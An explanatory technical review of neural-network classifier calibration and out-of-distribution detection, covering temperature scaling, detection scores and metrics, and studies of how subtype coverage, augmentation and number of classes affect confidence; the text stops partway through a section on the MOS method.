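# Does training a classifier on more diverse data improve its calibration and its detection of unfamiliar inputs?

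## What calibration, detection and dataset diversity mean

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one class from a fixed list. Developers train it on examples labeled with the correct class. Along with its answer, a classifier usually gives a number between 0 and 1 that people read as the probability that the answer is right. A hospital could let the program classify the tissue slides on which this number is high and have a pathologist examine the rest.

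This arrangement is safe only if the program is calibrated, meaning that the number matches how often the program is right, so about nine in ten answers given at 90% are correct. The hospital also needs a warning when a slide belongs to none of the listed classes, for instance because it shows a type of tissue missing from the training examples. Detecting such slides is called out-of-distribution detection.

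More diverse training data seems likely to improve both calibration and the detection of unfamiliar inputs. Testing this takes care because "more diverse" can describe several different changes to the data, and a change that improves calibration can leave detection unchanged.

### Raw scores, softmax and confidence

Most current classifiers are neural networks. For every input, the network computes one raw score per class, known as a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of the $K$ classes into probabilities:

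$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

The exponentials make every value positive, and the division makes the values add up to one. The class with the highest probability is the classifier's answer, and that probability is its confidence. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 0, the confidence is 0.87.

This arithmetic doesn't ensure that 87% of such answers are right. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that the deep networks of the time tended to be overconfident. They explained that the training objective rewards a high probability for the correct class, so a network that already gets nearly all its training examples right can still improve on the objective by raising its confidence. On new inputs, that extra confidence is often unjustified.

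### Calibration error

If a classifier is perfectly calibrated, 80 of every 100 answers with a confidence of 0.8 are correct. To measure how far a real classifier falls short, researchers sort its predictions into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins:

$$\text{calibration error} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

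Here $B_m$ is the set of predictions in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of predictions. This measure is usually called expected calibration error (ECE), and lower values indicate better calibration.

For example, a classifier might make 100 predictions at a confidence of 0.9 and get 80 right, a gap of 10 points between confidence and accuracy. It might make another 100 at 0.6 and get 55 right, a gap of 5 points. Each bin holds half of the predictions, so the calibration error is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5 points.

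The result depends on the width of the bins. Suppose the classifier had got 70 of the 100 answers at 0.6 right. It would be underconfident there by 10 points and overconfident at 0.9 by 10 points, yet a single wide bin would show an average confidence of 0.75, an accuracy of 0.75 and no error. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that binning can hide errors in this way. If the bins are very narrow, each contains few predictions, so its measured accuracy varies more by chance. For a squared version of the measure, *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) proves that the binned estimate is biased, and that the bias becomes negligible only when the sample grows faster than the number of bins. To choose the bins, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses an algorithm that creates as many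 as it can while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

Some papers also square the gaps before averaging them, then take the square root of the average. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika, 2019) does this for one of its two measures. With this method, the calibration error for the 200 predictions in the first example is 7.9 instead of 7.5. Small differences between calibration errors from different papers therefore mean little.

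### Temperature scaling

The most popular repair for a miscalibrated classifier is temperature scaling. It divides every logit by one number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{e^{z_1/T} + \dots + e^{z_K/T}}$$

A temperature of 2 turns logits of 4, 2 and 0 into 2, 1 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.87 to 0.67. The order of the classes stays the same, so the classifier's answers and accuracy don't change. Mattei and Loureiro (2026) prove in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that no other linear adjustment of the logits has this property.

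Developers choose the value of $T$ that minimises the average negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to the correct label, using labelled examples held back from training. In one test by Guo and colleagues, this cut the calibration error of a 152-layer network from 5.48% to 1.86% on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

The fit goes wrong if the classifier makes no mistakes on the held-out examples, because the best $T$ is then zero and the confidence of every answer becomes 1. Mattei and Loureiro note that the most likely cause is a held-out set that is too small. Guo and colleagues assume that training, held-out and test data all come from the same distribution. If the distribution shifts, a temperature fitted on familiar data is not guaranteed to keep the classifier calibrated. Accuracy and calibration both get worse under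 such shifts, according to earlier work reviewed in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021).

### Known inputs, outliers and covariate shift

A known input comes from the same distribution and the same classes as the training data. An outlier belongs to none of the training classes, so whether an input is an outlier depends on what those classes are. For example, a photograph of a car is an outlier for an animal classifier but a known input for a vehicle classifier.

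*Domain Feature Collapse* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2025) separates in-domain outliers, which are close to the training data, from out-of-domain outliers, which are far from it. In one of its examples, a classifier learns classes such as residential and industrial land from satellite images. A satellite image of a forest, a class held out of training, is an in-domain outlier, and a handwritten digit is an out-of-domain outlier. For a tissue classifier, an unseen type of tissue would be in-domain and the same digit out-of-domain.

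Benchmarks more often divide outliers into near and far. In *OpenOOD* (2022), a collection of detection tests, near outliers differ from known inputs only in meaning, while far outliers also differ visibly in domain. The two sets of terms don't match exactly. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the successor to *OpenOOD*, sorts the outliers for ImageNet by how hard they were to detect in practice. Yang and colleagues point out that for a classifier of X-rays, the standard near and far sets are both out-of-domain.

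Covariate shift is a change in how inputs look while the set of correct labels stays the same. A blurred photograph of a dog still shows a dog, so a good classifier should label it as a dog and a good detector should not flag it. Some authors also call such inputs out-of-distribution, but they are not outliers in the sense used for detection.

### Four detection scores

A detector computes an outlier score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. Many detectors need no training of their own and use numbers the classifier already produces.

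The simplest detection method uses the classifier's confidence itself, called the maximum softmax probability (MSP). A low value suggests an outlier. Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel proposed MSP as a baseline in 2016. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) report in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it remains competitive even on more sophisticated benchmarks.

Softmax throws away the overall level of the logits. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give exactly the same probabilities as logits of 1, −1 and −3. The energy score keeps the level, because it is the negative logarithm of the sum in the softmax denominator:

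$$E = -\log\left(e^{z_1} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The energy is about −4.1 for the higher logits and −1.1 for the lower ones. A high energy suggests an outlier, assuming that familiar inputs produce large logits. The name comes from statistical physics, where the same sum of exponentials is called the partition function.

Mahalanobis distance goes one step further back, to the network's features, which are the numbers in its last internal layer before the logits. The method computes the mean $\mu_c$ of the features for each training class and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features vary together. The outlier score of an input with features $h$ is its distance to the nearest class mean:

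$$\min_c\,(h - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)$$

The matrix makes a deviation count for more in a direction where training examples vary little.

Nearest-neighbour distance also uses features, but not class means. It is the distance from the input to its $K$-th closest training example, and a large distance suggests an outlier. Yang and colleagues set $K$ to 50 in one of their detectors. The method doesn't require the classes to form clusters of any particular shape.

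### AUROC and FPR95

To grade a detector, researchers run it on a mixture of known inputs and outliers. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random outlier gets a higher outlier score than a random known input. A perfect detector reaches 100%, and guessing gives 50%. AUROC is convenient because it needs no threshold for flagging outliers, but a user of the detector has to choose one. In *Beyond AUROC & Co. for Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance*, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues criticise the usual metrics for ignoring this choice and propose one that penalises poor separation between the two groups.

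FPR95 (FPR stands for "false positive rate") is the share of outliers accepted as known when the threshold is set to accept 95% of known inputs. Lower is better. This definition treats known inputs as the positive class. Many authors treat outliers as the positive class instead, so their FPR95 is the share of known inputs wrongly flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers.

FPR95 can differ greatly depending on whether known images or outliers are the positive class. Suppose a test has 100 of each, and a higher score means an image looks more unfamiliar. Ninety of the known images score below every outlier, and ten odd-looking ones score above every outlier. If known images are the positive class, the threshold must accept 95 of them, including at least five of the odd ones. It then accepts every outlier too, so FPR95 is 100%. If outliers are the positive class, the threshold must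 flag 95 of them, and it wrongly flags only the ten odd images, so FPR95 is 10%. AUROC is 90% either way.

Both conventions are in use. In pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*, outliers are positive, while in the code of detectors, another software library, known inputs are positive. Zhang and colleagues treat outliers as positive. Yang and colleagues appear to do the same, since they use the OpenOOD software and count as false positives the known images that their filter rejects. Comparing FPR95 across papers therefore requires checking which convention each one uses.

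### Calibration without detection

A classifier can be almost perfectly calibrated and still give no sign of unfamiliar inputs. Imagine one that is right on 85% of known inputs and always reports a confidence of 0.85. All its predictions fall into one bin, where confidence equals accuracy, and its calibration error is zero. But its confidence is 0.85 for an outlier too, so MSP has an AUROC of 50%. (The energy and the features of the underlying network would be as informative as before.)

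Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, built such a classifier to show how easily calibration figures can mislead. They estimated a popular image network's accuracy on 10,000 ImageNet pictures and used that number as its confidence on each of 40,000 others. The calibration error was 0.18 points, compared with 9.42 for the original network and 2.59 after temperature scaling, and accuracy stayed at 85.14%. But the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class more than doubled, because this measure also penalises uninformative confidence. They recommend always reporting such a measure alongside calibration error.

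Detection can also stay the same while calibration changes. In a two-class classifier, MSP depends only on the gap between the two logits. Dividing both by any temperature changes every confidence but never the order of the inputs, so AUROC doesn't move, however good or bad the calibration becomes. (With more classes the order can shift.)

The split arises because calibration concerns averages over known inputs, whereas detection requires different scores for known inputs and outliers. None of the classes is correct for an outlier. Li and colleagues argue that uncertainty about the label differs from unfamiliarity. A classifier of cats and dogs may assign low confidence to an ambiguous picture of a cat, which is a known input, and high confidence to an airplane that shares some feature with cats or dogs.

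They raise a similar objection to feature distances. After training a network on pictures of airplanes, cats and trucks, they tested whether Mahalanobis distance could pick out dogs. Its AUROC was 53.7%, barely above chance, because the features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats. The network had never been trained to tell the two apart. More varied training data might therefore help detection, since a network needs richer features to make finer distinctions among its training classes, but those features may not be the ones needed to detect a particular outlier.

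### Five meanings of "more diverse data"

Researchers who compare narrow with diverse training data may vary any of five things, and a result about one may not apply to the others.

A more diverse dataset may have more classes, such as 100 kinds of object instead of 10. Of the five changes, only adding classes necessarily alters which inputs count as outliers, because each new class turns some former outliers into known inputs. The remaining outliers can then resemble more classes, and in experiments on ImageNet, detection got worse as the number of classes grew.

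Researchers may also have kept the same classes and added variety within them, such as more subtypes, more cameras or hospitals, or more visual styles. The relevant idea here is coverage, meaning how much of the variety encountered in use appears in the training data. A subtype missing from the training data is easy to confuse with an outlier, but it still has a correct label. If a classifier has a class for dogs but its training data contains no poodles, it should ideally still label a poodle as a dog.

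Dataset diversity also includes variety of domain. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) defines a training set as single-domain when all its classes share one visual context, such as a sensor or a style, that doesn't indicate an image's class. Having many classes doesn't make a set multi-domain. Yang and colleagues count Food-101, with 101 dishes, as a single domain, and CIFAR-10, with ten classes of animals and vehicles, as several.

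Diversity can also come from data other than the task's labelled data. Developers often train a network first on a large general corpus (pre-training) and then on the task data (fine-tuning). A broader pre-training corpus may give the network richer features even if the task data doesn't change. Developers can also vary the example outliers used in outlier exposure, which trains a classifier to give near-uniform probabilities on inputs from outside its classes.

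A developer can train a language model, a network that generates text, to estimate whether its own answers are right. The fifth kind of diversity is the range of subjects covered by the questions used for that training. The training leaves the model's knowledge of the subjects largely unchanged.

### Confounds

Comparing a narrow training set with a diverse one is informative about diversity only if the two sets differ little in other ways, which is rare.

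Dataset size is the most obvious confounder. More classes or domains usually mean more examples, and a larger dataset may help for reasons unrelated to its variety. Holding the total constant doesn't fully solve the problem, because adding classes then leaves fewer examples of each. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard sets of small photographs, both contain 50,000 training images, but CIFAR-10 has 5,000 for each of its 10 classes, while CIFAR-100 has only 500 for each of its 100.

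Accuracy changes too. Guo and colleagues trained the same type of 110-layer network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured calibration errors of 4.6% and 16.53%. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number, reduced these errors to 0.83% and 1.26%. That removed nearly all of the difference, so the raw gap is weak evidence that adding classes harms calibration. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* recommends looking at calibration after temperature scaling because the raw figures can hide trends between models. Accuracy can also affect detection. A classifier that is inaccurate on its known inputs gives many of them low confidence, which makes them hard to distinguish from outliers using MSP.

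The training recipe can matter more than the data. On the same CIFAR-100 images, a small five-layer network had a calibration error of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a 110-layer network. Guo and colleagues also saw calibration change with the network's width, batch normalisation (a step that standardises the numbers inside the network) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), although they do not claim that these caused the changes. Studies of pre-training are especially likely to mix differences in recipe with differences in data. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned their pre-trained networks on the CIFAR sets for 10 passes through the data without dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training), but trained the networks without pre-training for 100 passes with dropout. These settings are sensible for each kind of network, but they mean the corpus was not the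 only difference.

Overlap between training data and test outliers can make detection look better than it is. In the first version of OpenOOD, some of the outliers offered for training came from the same categories as the test outliers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this turned detection into ordinary classification. In the new version, they separated the categories and removed 1,203 test images whose content overlapped with CIFAR. Pre-training makes overlap harder to check for, because an image absent from the fine-tuning data may still have been in the pre-training data.

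## Classifiers tested on subtypes missing from their training data

If a company trains a face classifier on photographs of its own employees, the training data will include no children and few old people. Its customers' photographs will include both, and the classifier's labels apply to them too. Li and Hoiem (2018), in *Improving Confidence Estimates for Unfamiliar Examples*, tested this situation by training classifiers on some subtypes of each class and testing them on others. They call test images of the kind seen in training "familiar" and the rest "unfamiliar".

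They set up four tasks:

- Labelling faces as male or female. The familiar faces are 18 to 59 years old, and the unfamiliar ones are younger or older.
- Telling cats from dogs. Training covers 20 dog breeds and 9 cat breeds, which leaves 5 dog breeds and 3 cat breeds as unfamiliar.
- Sorting animals into mammals, birds, fishes, and reptiles and amphibians. Half of the ImageNet classes in each group are familiar and half are not.
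- Spotting 20 kinds of object in photographs. Here no subtype is held out. The familiar and unfamiliar images come from two collections, PASCAL VOC and MS COCO, that different people gathered at different times.

The first three tasks isolate the effect of coverage within classes, because the list of labels stays fixed, every test image belongs to a class on that list, and only the subtypes differ between the two test sets. Since no test image belongs to a new class, the tasks can't show whether a classifier would detect one. Li and Hoiem deliberately left out such inputs, for example a pizza shown to a cat and dog classifier.

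### Accuracy and confidence on unfamiliar subtypes

Li and Hoiem pre-trained an 18-layer network on photographs of places and fine-tuned it on the familiar images of each task. They measured calibration error and the confident-error rate, which is how often the network was wrong when its confidence was at least 99%. This rate should be below 1% for a calibrated classifier. Each cell below gives the result for familiar images first and unfamiliar images second.

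| Task | Label error | Calibration error (points) | Confident-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 2.8% → 14.7% | 1.3 → 10.9 | 0.5% → 6.0% |
| Cat or dog | 1.6% → 9.5% | 1.0 → 7.8 | 0.4% → 5.3% |
| Animal groups | 10.4% → 29.1% | 4.8 → 18.7 | 1.3% → 8.7% |
| Objects | 19.5% → 45.5% | 0.5 → 1.0 | 0.2% → 0.5% |

In the three tasks with held-out subtypes, confident errors were 6 to 13 times as common on unfamiliar images. The object classifier stayed well calibrated on both collections, which both came from the photo site Flickr. (Its label error is one minus mean average precision, a ranking measure, so it isn't comparable with the other three.)

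The absence of some ages from the training data may not explain the whole difference. A toddler's sex is probably harder to tell from a photograph than an adult's, so a classifier trained on all ages might also do worse on toddlers. Li and Hoiem didn't train one for comparison.

A larger study, *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy* (2026), found the same pattern. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu call theirs the first systematic study of calibration on unseen subtypes, although Li and Hoiem had already measured it on smaller sets. Their largest test uses 25 broad categories from ImageNet, with 383 subtypes for training and 3,872 others for testing. They trained five kinds of network without pre-training. A 50-layer network's accuracy fell from 91.0% on seen subtypes to 60.7% on unseen ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%, so its calibration error rose from 2.5 to 21.7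 points.

The confidence values also became less useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. Su and colleagues computed the probability that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. This probability was 15 to 18 points lower on unseen subtypes in most of their datasets. Temperature scaling does little to fix this, because it mostly preserves the order of the confidence values.

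### Why confidence stays high

Training adjusts a network to minimise the average

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} -\log p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a training input, $y_i$ its correct label and $p$ the probability the network gives to that label. Only training inputs enter the sum. If none of them resembles a toddler's face, the network's probabilities for toddlers can take almost any value without affecting the result. Li and Hoiem therefore call the predicted probabilities "unregulated and unstable" wherever training inputs hardly ever occur. In support they cite experiments by Novak and colleagues, in which networks were more robust to small changes in an input if the input lay close to the training data.

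This argument explains why the probabilities may be wrong, but not why they tend to be too high. A proof by Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, fills in the missing step for a simple case. They consider a linear classifier with two classes and only three possible inputs, each a vector of length one:

- $v$ belongs to class A and turns up half the time.
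- $-v$ belongs to class B and turns up almost half the time.
- $v'$ also belongs to class B but lies at 45 degrees to $v$. It turns up with probability $1/(20n)$, where $n$ is the number of training examples.

With at least 95% probability, the training set contains no $v'$. The classifier then only has to separate $v$ from $-v$, and it does so along the line between them. Larger weights keep lowering the average above, so training makes the weights as large as allowed. Since $v'$ lies on the same side as $v$, the classifier wrongly assigns it to class A, and the large weights push its confidence towards 1.

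A training set 50 times as large contains $v'$ more than 90% of the time. The classifier then gets all three inputs right, with the same confidence as before. Zhao and colleagues present this as a result about dataset size, but the extra examples help only because they include the rare input. In this case, better coverage improves calibration only by raising accuracy.

Su and colleagues added noise, blur and other corruptions to images of the seen subtypes until the 50-layer network lost as much accuracy as it had on unseen subtypes. Averaged over four datasets, its confidence fell by 17.3 points on the corrupted images and by 9.9 on the unseen subtypes. Li and Hoiem's argument also applies to heavily corrupted images, since they are absent from the training data, yet the network was much less overconfident on them. The argument seems right, but it doesn't predict how overconfident a network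 will be on a particular kind of unfamiliar input.

### How far temperature scaling and ensembles help

Li and Hoiem tried several remedies, and an ensemble worked best. They trained ten copies of the network from different random starting values and averaged the predicted probabilities. Where training data is scarce, the copies tend to disagree, which lowers the averaged confidence. The table gives results on unfamiliar images only, with calibration error first and the confident-error rate second.

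| Task | One network | With temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten scaled networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male or female | 10.9 / 6.0% | 8.7 / 2.3% | 7.7 / 1.0% |
| Cat or dog | 7.8 / 5.3% | 6.0 / 2.2% | 4.2 / 1.3% |
| Animal groups | 18.7 / 8.7% | 11.8 / 2.6% | 8.0 / 1.3% |

The ensemble brought confident errors close to the 1% that a calibrated classifier should stay under, but it reduced calibration error much less. Its calibration error on unfamiliar images was still 4.2 to 8.0 points, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 points on familiar images after temperature scaling alone. The ensemble also needs ten times the computation per image.

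Temperature scaling falls short because the two groups of images need different temperatures. Suppose a two-class classifier always reports a confidence of 98.5% and is right on 97% of familiar images and 85% of unfamiliar ones. A temperature of 1.2 lowers the confidence to 97%, which is correct for the familiar images but 12 points too high for the unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar images would need a temperature of 2.4, but a temperature fitted on familiar images would be close to 1.2.

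In Li and Hoiem's tasks, the fitted temperatures were too low for unfamiliar images, and raising them would have improved the predicted probabilities there while barely worsening them on familiar images. They suggest collecting a small validation set sampled differently from the training data. Su and colleagues found that fitting the temperature on unseen subtypes closes most of the calibration gap. When they fitted it on seen subtypes instead, the calibration error of their 50-layer network on unseen ImageNet subtypes fell only from 21.7 to 17.8 points.

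The validation images may not have to belong to the task. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, a 2025 comparison of calibration methods, reports that adding pictures of textures to the validation images used for fitting improved calibration on shifted images, for networks trained from scratch. Adding about one texture picture for every ten ordinary validation images worked well.

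Another option is to raise the temperature only for images that look unfamiliar. Li and Hoiem used

$$T(x) = T_0 + T_1 \cdot \text{novelty}(x)$$

where the novelty score comes from an existing outlier detector. When they fitted $T_0$ and $T_1$ on familiar images, $T_1$ usually came out as zero, perhaps because those images contained too little novelty to show that the second term was useful. When they let themselves fit the numbers on a mixture that included unfamiliar faces, this method gave better probabilities than the ensemble.

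Even with suitable validation data, the method needs a score that differs between seen and unseen subtypes, and standard scores separate them only weakly. Su and colleagues used MSP to distinguish unseen subtypes from seen ones and got an AUROC of 72% to 74% on their ImageNet-based sets and 56% on a set of plant and animal species. Mahalanobis distance got 45% to 47%, slightly worse than guessing. Su and colleagues attribute this to training only on broad labels, which doesn't require the network's features to distinguish the subtypes within a category.

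The unseen subtypes have valid labels, so these AUROCs don't measure outlier detection in the usual sense. The low scores mean that an outlier detector won't also flag when the classifier is likely to be wrong about an unfamiliar breed.

### More subtypes for the same number of images

The results so far compare two test sets for one training set. A test of whether adding subtypes helps would have to vary the number of subtypes in the training set while keeping its size the same, because size also affects calibration. *Beyond Accuracy*, a 2026 study of networks for satellite images, used training sets ranging from 1% to 75% of the available data and found that calibration was worst with little data.

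Su and colleagues kept the number of training images per category fixed and spread them over one to four subtypes. With one subtype, the calibration error was 31 points higher on unseen subtypes than on seen ones. This difference shrank with each added subtype, reaching 23 points with four.

This is the most direct evidence here that variety within classes improves calibration, although it covers a narrow range. The difference fell by about a quarter. It would have halved if it had shrunk in proportion to one over the square root of the number of subtypes, a rate that Su and colleagues consider plausible. Some of the 8-point drop may also come from worse calibration on the seen subtypes rather than better calibration on the unseen ones.

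Uncontrolled comparisons show the same pattern. In the large ImageNet test, the number of training subtypes varied from a few for fungi to 117 for dogs. The network was less overconfident on unseen subtypes when their category had more training subtypes, with a rank correlation of −0.82, and it stayed well calibrated on dogs. Its accuracy on a category's seen subtypes didn't help predict this overconfidence. In the species test, where training covered 3,427 species from 25 biological orders, accuracy on unseen species fell by only 7 to 13 points, compared with 29 to 40 on the other datasets.

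More varied unlabelled images helped less. Li and Hoiem trained a single network to imitate their ensemble, first on the familiar images alone and then with unlabelled images from a related collection, such as celebrity portraits for the face task. Adding the portraits reduced the calibration error on unfamiliar faces from 8.6 to 7.5 points. The gains on the other tasks were similarly modest, and the method didn't consistently beat temperature scaling. The network can learn from the extra images where the ensemble is unsure, but the images contain no new information about the correct labels.

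### Uneven quality within one training set

Developers who broaden a dataset often draw on sources with less reliable labels or fewer examples. Zhao and colleagues studied how this unevenness affects confidence by damaging the training data for half of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100.

In one experiment, they gave each training image in the damaged classes a 30% chance of receiving a random label. The network became underconfident on those classes, with an average confidence of 62.7% and an accuracy of 68.9%. On the clean classes it was slightly overconfident, with an average confidence of 78.1% and an accuracy of 76.8%. They attribute this to the classifier learning how reliable its training labels are. If 30% of the labels for some input are wrong, the best confidence for that input during training is 70%, even if test labels are always correct.

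In another experiment they kept the labels but removed 90% of the images in half of the classes. On the reduced classes, accuracy was 39.6% and average confidence was 72.8%, a gap of 33 points. On the full classes the gap was 7 points. Su and colleagues also had fewer images of each subtype as they added subtypes, but the number of images in each category the network had to recognise stayed the same, so their result doesn't contradict this one.

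A single temperature can't correct overconfidence on some classes and underconfidence on others, because it raises or lowers all confidences together. When Zhao and colleagues cut half of the classes to 5% of their images, temperature scaling improved calibration on the large classes and worsened it on the small ones. They propose a separate temperature for each predicted class. On CIFAR-10 with noisy labels in half of the classes, the calibration error of the worst class was 21.1 points without correction, 13.9 with one temperature and 5.5 with separate temperatures.

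Opposite errors in two classes cancel if they fall into the same bin, so the overall calibration error can hide the problem. This sometimes made a single temperature look better than separate ones. The remedy also depends on good validation data. Zhao and colleagues fitted their temperatures on a clean, balanced set, which a developer with noisy or scarce training data may not have.

### Variety from image augmentation

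Augmentation is an easier way to add variety. The developer alters existing training images, for instance by rotating them, shifting their colours or adding noise, and keeps their labels. This varies the images' appearance but adds no new breeds or species.

In *Data Diversity as Implicit Regularization*, Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2024) measured how data augmentation affects calibration. They fine-tuned CLIP, a network pre-trained on captioned images, on 10,000 photographs in 34 classes from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same kinds of object in several styles. They compared ten kinds of augmentation with none, and tested the fine-tuned models on new photographs and on clip art, infographics, paintings and sketches. The change of style is a covariate shift, so this test differs from one on unseen subtypes.

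In Ba and colleagues' tests on DomainNet, augmentation did not reliably improve calibration, although they conclude that it gave better calibration for both photographs and other styles. On photographs, the calibration error was 1.6 points without augmentation, and none of the ten methods lowered it. On the other styles, the error was 20.1 points without augmentation and averaged 20.3 across the ten methods, four of which lowered it and six of which raised it. The best result was 17.3, from TrivialAugment, which applies one random alteration to each image. The worst was 24.3, from AutoAugment, which uses combinations of alterations found by an automated search.

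The pattern was similar on Office-Home, a smaller collection of images of everyday objects in several styles. All ten methods raised the calibration error on the style used for training. On the other styles, six lowered it and four raised it, mostly by a point or less.

Some of the gains may have little to do with variety. TrivialAugment cut the calibration error on the other DomainNet styles by 2.8 points, but it also raised accuracy there by 3.1 points, so confidence may hardly have changed. With unaltered images and a suitable amount of weight decay, Ba and colleagues got the same accuracy and a calibration error of 18.2 points, nearly as low as TrivialAugment's.

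They also measured how varied each augmented dataset was, using the Vendi score:

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

The $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the images' similarity matrix, scaled to add up to one. The score is 1 if all images are identical and equals the number of images if no two are at all similar. Scores computed from raw pixels were often inconsistent with scores computed from a network's features. For pre-trained networks, only augmentations that increased the variety of the features improved accuracy, so altering images to look very different may still add little that the network can use.

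## ImageNet classifiers trained on only some of the classes

Adding classes, unlike adding subtypes, increases the number of labels, which may change how easily a detector spots outliers. ImageNet suits experiments on this because researchers can train on 50 or 500 of its 1,000 classes. Some researchers use a subset only to save computing time, so the size of the effect also matters for interpreting their results.

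### Detection with 50 to 1,000 classes

The most direct experiment comes from Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*. They trained 101-layer classifiers on randomly chosen sets of 50 to 1,000 ImageNet classes, with 700 training images per class. They tested every classifier on the same four sets of outliers: plants from the iNaturalist collection, nature scenes from the SUN and Places collections, and pictures of textures. They chose the plants and scenes so that none belonged to an ImageNet class.

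MSP's average FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with all 1,000, where the detector accepted about three in four outliers.

Neither harder outliers nor a shortage of data can explain this rise. The outliers stayed the same, and the training set grew from 35,000 to 700,000 images as the number of classes increased.

Huang and Li also ran a version with the total fixed at 35,000 training images, which leaves only 35 per class when there are 1,000 classes. Detection then got worse faster as classes were added. On the iNaturalist plants, MSP's FPR95 rose by 56.74 points between 50 and 1,000 classes, compared with 42.34 points (from 21.02% to 63.36%) when every class had 700 images. The two versions are identical at 50 classes, so the extra 14 points come from having fewer images of each class. The other three-quarters of the rise occurred even with 700 images per class.

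### What the network had already learned

The networks in this experiment had already learned from all of ImageNet, although Huang and Li describe them as trained on subsets of it. They say every experiment used BiT-S, a family of networks Google had trained on the full 1,000 classes. In the main experiments, they trained only the final layer, which turns features into logits, and froze the rest. They probably did the same when they varied the number of classes, since the result for 1,000 classes (76.94%) almost equals MSP's result in the main experiments (76.96%).

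The 50-class classifier therefore used features learned from all 1,000 classes. Because the features were the same throughout, the experiment isolates the effect of the number of classes the classifier has to choose from. But it doesn't show what happens when a network learns its features from only 50 classes.

Such a network might detect outliers much less well than the 17.34% suggests, because its features may not separate them from known images, as happened with the dogs in the first section. Detection generally improved when Huang and Li used larger bodies and still trained only the last layer, which also suggests that features matter. If narrow training gives poorer features, the true difference between a 50-class and a 1,000-class network could be well below 60 points.

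### Why a longer list of classes hurts

Two toy calculations illustrate how extra classes can weaken MSP. The numbers are invented.

The first is about known images. ImageNet has over 100 breeds of dog, and some look alike. Suppose a photograph fits four similar breeds equally well. If all four are classes, each gets a probability of 0.25, so MSP is 0.25 and the photograph looks like an outlier. If only one of the four is a class, that class gets nearly all the probability and MSP is close to 1. A random draw of 50 classes contains only about six breeds of dog, so such ties are rare. Even uncommon ties can raise FPR95, because it is measured with the threshold set to accept 95% of known images. If ties affect more than 5% of those images, the threshold has to drop to a level that many outliers also pass.

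The second calculation is about outliers. Suppose an outlier has a probability of 0.002 of resembling any given class closely enough to get a high confidence, independently for each class. The probability that it resembles at least one of $C$ classes is

$$1 - (1 - 0.002)^C$$

This is 9.5% for 50 classes and 86.5% for 1,000.

Independence is too strong an assumption, since an outlier that resembles one terrier probably resembles others. If the 1,000 classes formed 100 clusters of ten similar classes, and an outlier resembled either every class in a cluster or none of them, the second figure would be only 18.1%. By this reasoning, adding a class that looks unlike the existing ones raises an outlier's chance of a match more than adding another terrier does.

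*Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* (2021) contains a proof of a similar effect for an idealised case. Each class is a round cloud of points in feature space, and the centres of any two clouds are $\sqrt{2}\alpha$ apart. The outliers form another cloud, whose centre is at distance $\alpha$ from the centre of every class. An input's score is the sum over all classes of $e^{-d^2/2}$, where $d$ is its distance to the centre of the class, and a high score suggests a known input. Let $A(r)$ be the average contribution of one class to the score of inputs whose own cloud is centred at distance $r$ from it. With $k$ classes, the average score of known inputs exceeds that of outliers by

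$$D = A(0) + (k-1)\,A(\sqrt{2}\alpha) - k\,A(\alpha)$$

The contribution shrinks with distance, so $A(\alpha)$ is larger than $A(\sqrt{2}\alpha)$. Each added class therefore raises the average score of outliers more than that of known inputs, and $D$ falls. This result assumes that the outliers lie in the middle, equally close to every class, including each new one. A new class far from the outliers would hardly change their score.

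### Sorting the classes into groups

Huang and Li's remedy is the minimum others score (MOS). They sort the classes into eight broad groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts. Each group has its own softmax and one extra class called "others". A training image of a beagle has the label "beagle" in the animal group and "others" in the remaining seven. The classifier thus learns to recognize non-plants from pictures of animals and artifacts, without any example outliers.

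The outlier score is the lowest probability of "others" in any group:

$$\min_k\, p^{(k)}_{\text{others}}(x)$$

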